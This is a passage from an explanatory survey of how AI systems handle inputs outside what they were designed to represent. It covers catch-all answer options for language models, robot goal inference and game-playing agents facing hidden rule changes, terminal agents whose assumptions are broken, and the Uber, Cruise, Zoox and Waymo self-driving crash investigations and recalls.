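"Answer not found" did worst with every model, perhaps because it reads more like an error message than an answer. Llama 8B was more than twice as accurate with the best phrasing as with the worst, so a designer who adds a catch-all option should test several phrasings.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "None of the above" as a right or wrong option. Under the better of two training methods, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, because the model now chose it too often. The average of the two accuracies rose by about ten points, so training did more than move a threshold along the usual trade-off between missed novelties and false alarms. Accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged at about 63%.

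A model can correctly pick the catch-all option through faulty reasoning. In Song and colleagues' logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose "Something else" correctly 84% of the time, but its reasoning was correct in only 42% of the replies. A model that makes a mistake and gets a result that isn't on the list will choose "Something else", which is marked correct if the right answer isn't on the list either.

### How people do on the same kind of question

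Teachers have argued about "none of the above" for decades, partly because students can also get the mark without knowing the answer, by wrongly ruling out every other option. The option still makes questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study by David DiBattista and others in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That fall of about 20 points is in the middle of the range for Bedi and colleagues' six models. The tests were different, so these results can't be used to rank people against models, but they show that people's scores can fall sharply too.

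Góral and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with people, who also tended to follow the instruction and choose a wrong option. The researchers suspect that the people who rate answers for training pass this tendency on to the models, and they estimate an error rate of around 40% in one popular collection of such ratings. It is not yet known whether those errors cause the behaviour.

People did better than models in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, where 83 participants judged whether questions were answerable. But the participants first saw examples of both kinds and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out on their own that a question couldn't be definitively answered. Police line-ups may be a closer human parallel, since eyewitness research cited by Tam and colleagues has found that witnesses tend to pick someone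 even when they should pick nobody.

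## Experiments with robots and game-playing agents

Unlike a language model answering a multiple-choice question, a robot that misunderstands a person goes on to act on the mistake. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup to a table beside a person. She pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her, but the robot's list of things people might care about includes distance to the table and not distance to people. Her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wanted this and stays closer to the table for the rest of the task. Like the system with two wrong hypotheses about a coin, it chose the best explanation on its list, but the list did not include the right one.

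### A confidence parameter for each goal

The remedy in that paper, which Bobu and colleagues extended in 2020, starts from a model of how people choose. The robot describes each possible movement by a few *features*, such as how far the cup stays from the table. A goal is a set of weights on those features, and the weighted sum is the movement's *cost*, which a person with that goal wants to keep low. The model treats people as *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose cheap movements but sometimes miss:

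P(movement | goal, β) = e^(−β × cost of that movement) / (sum of e^(−β × cost) over all possible movements).

The number β sets how precise the person is. At β = 0 the person moves at random, with every movement equally likely, and at a very high β the person nearly always picks the best movement for the goal. Designers typically fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it along with the goal, so the robot assigns a probability to each pair of goal and β. If only low values of β are plausible for every goal, the person looks random whichever goal the robot assumes, which suggests that the right goal is missing from the robot's set.

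Suppose two robots each know two goals, "stay near the table" and "avoid the laptop", and consider three paths. A low path costs 0 under the table goal and 1 under the laptop goal. A path around the laptop costs 1 under the table goal and 0 under the laptop goal. A path that swings wide of the person costs 2 under the table goal and 3 under the laptop goal. One robot fixes β at 3. The other allows β to be 0 or 3 and starts with a probability of 25% on each of the four pairs of goal and β.

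| Path the person demonstrates | Probability of the table goal, β fixed at 3 | Probability of the table goal, β estimated | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 95.2% | 77.1% | 40.1% |
| Wide of the person | 95.2% | 50.2% | 99.6% |

The first robot reaches the same conclusion from both paths, because each path's cost is one unit lower under the table goal than under the laptop goal. The second robot learns almost nothing from the path that fits neither goal. It is also less sure than the first robot about the low path, since a person moving at random would choose that path a third of the time. It becomes less cautious when it compares more paths. The real system compared 1,500 paths and used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β.

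How a robot should respond to low confidence depends on its job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person could stop and ask what she meant, while one that only receives occasional corrections could ignore the push and carry on.

### Estimating confidence during a push

Comparing every goal with every β takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. The faster version checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it made in the listed features. Its estimate is

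β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much effort matters.

For example, take a robot that models only distance to the table, with k = 2 and λ = 1. A person who wants the cup lower pushes 5 units down and accidentally 1 unit sideways. The squared effort is 26, and pushing 5 units straight down would have lowered the cup as much with a squared effort of 25, so β is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. Another person, who wants the arm farther away, pushes 5 units sideways and 1 unit down. The squared effort is again 26, but pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup as much with a squared effort of 1, so β is 2 / (2 × 25) = 0.04.

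The robot converts β into a weight w between 0 and 1, which is near 1 when a listed goal probably explains the push. It then updates its goal by

new feature weight = old feature weight − α × w × (change in the feature),

where α is the step size. Older methods amount to setting w to 1 for every push. If α is 0.5 and the sideways push lowers the distance feature by 0.2, such a method raises the weight on staying near the table by 0.1 each time, so ten pushes raise it by 1. With a w of 0.05, ten pushes raise it by only 0.05.

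To set w, the researchers needed recorded pushes whose purpose they already knew, including pushes about features missing from the robot's list. This resembles training a detector on sample outliers, and it could fail in the same way if pushes about missing features in real use differ from the recorded ones.

### Tests with demonstrations and pushes

In simulation, an optimising program generated a perfect demonstration of staying near the table, a goal on the robot's list, and the robot identified that goal at the highest available value of β. When the program demonstrated keeping the cup away from a person's body, which was not on the list, the probability spread over all the listed goals at the lowest values of β.

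Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Avoiding a laptop was one of the robot's listed goals, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations of it led to high confidence in the right goal. When the participants instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was low for every listed goal.

Two further cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop. It missed the unlisted goal because that goal overlapped with a listed one. The opposite error appeared when people demonstrated staying close to the table. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked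 like a poor fit to a listed goal. Pooling all 12 demonstrations identified the right goal.

In the experiment on pushes, 12 other people each corrected one feature on request. The researchers then ran the same recordings through robots with different feature lists, so the same push could be about a listed feature in one analysis and an unlisted one in another. Estimated β was significantly higher for pushes about listed features (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for most pushes about unlisted ones.

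Both papers report an in-person study that tested whether the estimate improves behaviour. Twelve participants aged 18 to 30, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the relevant feature was on the robot's list in one task and missing from it in another. Every participant used both the older learning rule and the new one, in random order, without knowing how either worked.

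When the feature was missing, the new rule kept the robot's movements significantly closer to the ideal path (p = 0.001). When it was listed, the two rules performed about the same (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task that had been fine with the new rule (p = 0.0046). But they rated the two robots about equally on completing the task and understanding what the person wanted. This is plausible because the method prevents incorrect learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person wants. With 12 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

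Low confidence can come from a missing goal or from a bad model of how people move. Bobu and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish the two, as the gradual lowering of the cup showed. A longer list of goals makes a missing one harder to detect, because some listed goal will explain almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied corrections to establish that no single listed goal explains them all.

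### When the robot is wrong about the person's options

A robot whose hypothesis space includes a person's true goal can still infer the wrong one if it is mistaken about which options she was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

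The simulations used small grids in which a traveller heads for a goal square and may cross lava. The simulated person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred her preferences while assuming a different set. *Regret* is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knew her real options. The experiments left out cases where she chose a route the robot assumed was impossible, because the mistake would be obvious and the robot could fall back on a safe default. Each average below comes from 24 runs.

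| Options the robot assumes, compared with the real ones | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The first three errors were harmless on average. Where regret was negative, the mistaken robot did slightly better because its error happened to make it more confident in the truth. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped, because each harmful swap is then offset by an equally helpful one in the opposite direction. The median regret was zero for all five errors, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did.

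The last row had high regret because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot's model wrongly included shorter routes with less lava among her options. Her choice was the worst option in the model, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long trip through lava. A confidence parameter would probably not catch this error, because a preference for long routes through lava explains her choice very well.

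Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This makes the last error less likely, but it doesn't eliminate regret when the best option was unavailable to the person. In their one example based on a realistic human habit, the person considered only routes that end at the goal square, while the robot considered those and one more that avoided the lava. The regret was 0.67.

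### Sudden changes in games

Game-playing agents also have this problem, since an agent's list of hypotheses can be its model of the rules. If the model allows only one size of fine for leaving jail in Monopoly, a new fine is a novel input. The largest organised test of such changes was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reviews it.

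Ten teams built agents and six teams tested them. The testers hid the changes from the builders, because researchers who design both the agent and its test tend to prepare the agent for the changes they have in mind. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a Monopoly simulator called GNOME that keeps the development of agents separate from the game for this reason. Other test worlds included Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game VizDoom and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The teams also used image and activity recognition tasks.

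The programme sorted changes into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environment, goals and events. In chess, for instance, a change in relations might swap the starting positions of rooks and bishops, and a change in events might return captured pieces to the board after a delay.

Each trial began with normal games. At a point unknown to the agent, the testers introduced a change, which stayed for the rest of the trial. They compared the agent with a strong baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty, and looked at three abilities:

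- *Detection*, or noticing that something has changed. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported novelty after the change and not before. Testers also recorded false alarms and how many games passed before detection.
- *Characterisation*, or working out what has changed. The final phase required agents to describe it in terms agreed with the testers.
- *Adaptation*, or recovering performance. One measure divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another divides the agent's performance after the change by the sum of both agents' performance after it.

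Suppose the baseline wins 65% of games before the change and 30% after, and the agent wins 60% after. The first measure is 60/65, or 92%, and the second is 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. The testers also calculated both measures for the first tenth of the games after the change. They calculated the second measure for the last tenth too, which shows how far an agent recovers over time.

### Results in Monopoly and other worlds

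*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that predicts the next state of the board and reports novelty when the actual state differs. To identify what changed, the agent looks for a rule that would have produced the actual state. For example, a player with $500 who pays the usual $50 to leave jail should have $450 left. If the player has $477, the agent tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that only $23 fits.

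This search is also a closed hypothesis space, although a much larger one. It can find a new value for a rule if the designers thought that value might change. If the game had started paying players a bonus when they left jail, the search would still have returned a smaller fine, which would match the amount of money but be the wrong explanation.

An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 hidden changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except 20% of those in the hardest category of relations. It missed those because some rules take effect only when a player does something specific. For example, one changed rule applied only to a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive, so an agent that never collected them could not notice the change. Unlike a classifier, which receives whatever photograph arrives,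 a game-playing agent influences which changes it can detect by how it plays.

The adaptation scores are harder to interpret because they mostly reflect how strong the agent already was. Its win rate was between 113% and 152% of the baseline's after the change, but it had been between 122% and 150% before, and this ratio fell in five of the nine combinations of type and difficulty. Thai and colleagues' internal comparison isolates the benefit better. Turning on the agent's novelty handling raised its win rate from 76% to 83% after changes in actions, from 68% to 82% after changes in relations and from 73% to 90% after changes in interactions.

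Results from an earlier agent in the same programme show that detecting changes and winning games can be only weakly connected. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that the agent detected between 32% and 90% of changes, depending on which of nine categories they belonged to. In one category where it detected 32% of changes, it won 82% of its games, more than the 76% it won with no change. In another it detected 48% of changes but won only 29% of its games, while its best competitor won 43%.

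Holder and colleagues likewise conclude from the whole programme that performance after a change did not directly depend on accurate detection, because some agents played in ways that the change did not disturb. Being able to characterise a change did not significantly improve adaptation either. Their review gives lessons instead of scores for each world, but it reports that people still handled new physics in Angry Birds better than AI agents did. That comparison used *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tasks that covers all eight types of change.

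Other SAIL-ON agents try to repair their own models. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe HYDRA, which detects when events diverge from its plan and searches for changes to its model that would explain them. Its test worlds included Angry Birds, CartPole and a Minecraft-like game. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) aim to characterise a change from the few observations available just after it happens. According to Holder and colleagues, Coltrane writes small changes to its model as short programs, which allows more kinds of change than choosing a new value for a fixed rule.

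### Language-model agents when an assumption breaks

The SAIL-ON agents were mostly built around explicit models of their worlds. A language model working at a computer's command line has no written list of rules, but it still makes assumptions, such as that it can save files in a certain folder. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such an assumption stops being true. Their program studies successful attempts at a task, identifies an unstated assumption behind them and changes the computer so that the assumption is false, while leaving the instructions the same. They kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed and an adapted one worked.

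Seven models attempted 345 pairs of tasks five times each. The table gives success rates on the largest set, 140 pairs from a collection called Endless Terminals.

| Model | Original task | Changed task | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
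| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Skill on the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash but ended 12 points behind it. The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues built the changes from its attempts and discarded any changed task that it never solved.

Noticing the change was rarely the main difficulty. GPT-5.5 recognised it in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated the step that had just failed. A judge built on GPT-5.5, one of the models being compared, labelled these stages, so the exact figures depend on its judgement. In a more direct test, stating the change in the instructions recovered 72%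 of the lost performance on average.

This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON's finding that characterising a change helped little, but the two tests used different kinds of change. Many Monopoly changes barely affect a good strategy, so an agent loses little by misunderstanding them. Singh and colleagues selected changes that break the strategy, and an agent usually has to know what went wrong before it can choose another route.

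Training on unchanged tasks raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half raised success on changed tasks to 29%, and having the model also state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised it to 38%. On a harder set of tasks from a different source, however, training with changed tasks raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

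Language models might also supply the goal that a robot's designer left out. Dietterich distinguishes what a system can represent from what its designers know. The robot arm's model lacked the goal of not crowding people, although anyone could have told its designer that people dislike being crowded. Dietterich argues that large pre-trained models nearly eliminate this difference, although what they have learned may be unreliable. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues applies the idea to goals by using a language model to propose dishes. It has to find a dish that fits what a person says and does, whereas the robot arm would need to turn "farther from me" into a feature it can measure and use to plan its movements.

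### What laboratory studies cannot show

In all these experiments, someone had to think of the missing goal or the new rule. The cup's angle and its distance from a person are easy to name and measure. Hiding a change from the people who build an agent prevents them from preparing for it, but the testers still had to imagine the change and program it into a simulator. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy also makes results harder for other scientists to check.

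As in the image benchmarks, novelty is far more common in these experiments than it may be in real use. Half of the tasks in the in-person robot study involved a missing feature, and every SAIL-ON trial was designed to include a change.

Bobu and colleagues showed participants in the robot study the ideal path first, so that everyone would correct the robot towards the same target. This made the learning rules comparable, but someone at home chooses her own goals, and may want two things at once or change her mind halfway through. They leave goals that change over time to later work.

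The adaptation scores count only performance on the original task, so an agent gets no credit for recognising that it cannot handle a situation and stopping. For a robot beside a person, stopping might be the best choice. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that an agent could overcome, so stopping was never the right answer in their tests. Wrongly continuing also had mild consequences, such as a failed file operation or a lost game. These experiments can measure how often an agent misreads a change, but not how much harm the same mistake would cause in a machine moving fast among people.

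## Crash investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

Unlike laboratory studies, crash investigations examine failures that caused real harm. A self-driving car's records show what its software did, often to a tenth of a second. Two crashes have detailed public records. In 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a driverless taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Recall reports from 2026 describe newer failures in less detail.

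### Tempe, March 2018

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software was approaching at about 45 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States.

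The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a laser scanner. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its type. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of driving along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Type given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
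|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later types) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Standing still after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
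| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The predictions kept returning to "standing still" because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. If someone is 5 metres from the car's lane and 4 metres from it a second later, she is approaching at a metre per second. Without the earlier position, the software has only the 4-metre distance and cannot calculate her speed. It reclassified Herzberg so often that it never built up a record of her walking across the road.

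The list of object types included pedestrians, but the software never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Even when the software recognised a pedestrian, it assigned them no explicit goal if they were away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if their label stayed the same for long enough. Herzberg therefore belonged to a known object type, but her goal was missing from the list of goals.

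Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the cars drove themselves, and Uber's training course included practice with such pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. The case fits Dietterich's distinction between what a system can represent and what its designers know, because Uber's staff knew that people cross outside crosswalks but the software could not use that knowledge.

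### What the planner did with "other"

A catch-all category is supposed to protect a system when no other category fits. Uber's software used its catch-all, "other," 5.2 seconds before impact and several times after that, but it didn't help because of the rules in the *planner*, the part of the software that chooses the car's movements. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so the planner treated the object's current position as permanent. It counted the object as a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path.

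Under these rules, the car was less cautious about an object it could not identify than about one it could. The rules allowed that a recognised bicycle might move along its lane, but treated an unidentified object as stationary. That assumption is probably right for most things a car can't identify, such as a bag or debris, so it could cause no trouble for a long time, but it is wrong when the object is a person walking.

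The software could have predicted Herzberg's path without identifying what she was. The road's measurements suggest that she walked roughly 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds before impact, a brisk walking pace. Four seconds before impact, extending a straight line through her positions up to that point would have put her in the car's lane about a second before the car arrived.

Uber's revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its type changes, and it includes crossing the road outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber ran the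 test itself, on the one crash its engineers had been studying, and the new version contained other changes.

### The second without braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this *action suppression*. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator to the delay.

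If the hazard remained after one second, the software checked whether the hardest braking it allowed could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked that hard. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

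Uber told investigators that it had adopted the suppression because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. This concern was reasonable, because even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated collisions caused by unnecessary hard braking in cars run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, and closed the case after Zoox updated its software in 2024.

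By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph if its brakes had reached 7 metres per second squared immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop completely within the limits on both deceleration and its build-up, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The one-second suppression of braking made the outcome worse, but most of the time to brake had already passed while the software was making wrong predictions.

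The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

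The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak supervision of operators. In late 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The crash therefore shows how a missing goal can get past several safeguards when each relies on another to work, though it doesn't show that a missing goal is enough to kill someone.

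Uber dropped the suppression after the crash and reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In Tempe, its cars had been allowed to reach 45 mph, a speed at which a false alarm would have been more dangerous and the software would have had to judge objects from farther away.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis with no one in the driver's seat. On the evening of October 2, 2023, one was crossing an intersection beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing the road ahead against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

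Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the crash and filed a redacted version of the findings with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines in that filing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The table uses both accounts.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
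|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | Rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her continuously | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
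| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels triggers another stop | Falling |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

Cruise's software had correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian and tracked her for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled, it labelled her correctly only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because it detected something in the space ahead, without needing to identify it. Uber's planner had ignored an unidentified object until it was in the way, and Cruise's also reacted only once the object was in its lane. But Cruise's planner began braking less than 0.2 seconds after predicting a collision,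 whereas Uber's software waited a full second.

Cruise's post-collision rules were also cautious about unlabelled objects. They treated anything the car had hit as a person unless they classed it as a motor vehicle or large object. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent labelling of the woman did not contribute to the dragging.

These defaults helped very little in this crash. The car began braking about half a second after she landed and had slowed by only 0.5 mph at impact.

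### Whether the Cruise car could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid touching the woman. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a hazard they expect.

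Koopman points out that the car could physically have stopped in time, and that makers of self-driving cars often advertise superhuman reaction times. His stronger argument concerns the seconds before she landed. The car more than doubled its speed while she was still walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car then kept going at about the same speed while she was hit a few feet away. In its report for Cruise, Exponent partly supports him. It lists the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor, and accepts that some human drivers would have braked on seeing the first collision.

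### A wrong choice and two missing situations

After the impact, the car's response depended on whether its software placed the collision at the front, rear, left side or right side. The collision was at the front, but the software worked out the location from its tracking data, and in the last moments the lidar could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop.

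The software wrongly identified a side impact even though its list of possible impact locations was complete, so adding more locations would not have prevented the error. A test for novel inputs might well have found nothing unusual, because a side impact is a normal thing for a car to detect. The car's map also had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop even though the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause.

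Two other failures look like gaps in what the software could represent. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the software had predicted paths for both, and the paths were consistent with a collision. But it used them only to check whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. Exponent states that the software did not consider a collision between the two. Because the planner did not represent such a collision, it could not predict the consequences, such as a person landing in the next lane.

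The other apparent gap is a person underneath the car. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera the whole time the car dragged her. The software briefly detected them but never labelled or tracked them. Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with forgetting that a pedestrian had been there. The public evidence is weaker than for the first collision, because Cruise blacked out most of the pages on how the software interpreted events after the impact. The software may have had no way to represent a person under the car, or it may have had one and failed to use it.

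The woman's body was interfering with the left rear wheel, whose rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. When the difference grew large enough, the software detected that the car was not driving properly and stopped it. The check had nothing to do with pedestrians and, like Smyth's antenna monitor, responded to a mismatch without identifying the cause. According to Koopman, without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

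Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait for a person to look before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and saw and heard much of what was happening. But the car was already moving, because it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Earlier complaints about driverless taxis blocking traffic may explain the short wait. Other companies have made different choices. Zoox's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (NHTSA, 2025), describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff to take a closer look.

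In November 2023 Cruise told NHTSA that its cars might pull over when they should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. This was close to what had happened in the recent crash. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. The notice describes how the Nissan hit the woman, but it defines the defect as the Cruise car's behaviour after a collision, not its failure to anticipate that the first collision could throw her into its path.

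The sources deserve some caution. Exponent is known for working with defendants, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024). It relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's wider safety practices. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light, but his analysis uses the same reports, and nobody outside the company can check the missing pages. The findings that hurt Cruise, such as the wrong choice of side and the unnecessary second movement, are probably the most reliable.

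### The recalls of 2026

By 2026 thousands of driverless cars were on American roads, and most of the public information about their failures came from recall reports, which manufacturers write and the regulator publishes. The reports are a few pages long, and none of those described below includes a second-by-second record of the labels the software assigned. It is therefore difficult to tell whether the software lacked the right category or had it but chose another.

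On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox taxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas (location from The Next Web, *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*). The smoke hid the emergency scene, which had no traffic cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it out in reverse, and firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. No one was hurt.

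In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox explains that it recalled the software in all 105 of its cars because the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. The report describes the new software as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect smoke, which suggests that the old software had some way to represent smoke but failed to recognise it this time, rather than lacking the category. The field for the cause of the defect is blank. The report also does not identify what made the car brake, which could have been the smoke, a fire engine or an object it could not identify.

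Part of the pressure on Zoox came from the top US vehicle safety official. A week before the recall, the official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Emergency scenes are difficult for a system with a fixed list of categories, because what matters is often a combination of familiar things. A car may recognise a fire engine, a hose and a person in a helmet without having a category for a temporarily closed road.

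Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in six cases in Phoenix in April, cars passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

Waymo reports that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It says that in the Bay Area cases the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. These are different faults. A car that failed to recognise the roadworks had a perception problem, and may have lacked a suitable category. If the car recognised them but drove through to avoid another danger, it gave them too little weight. The description of the defect covers both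 faults, and the field for its cause is again blank.

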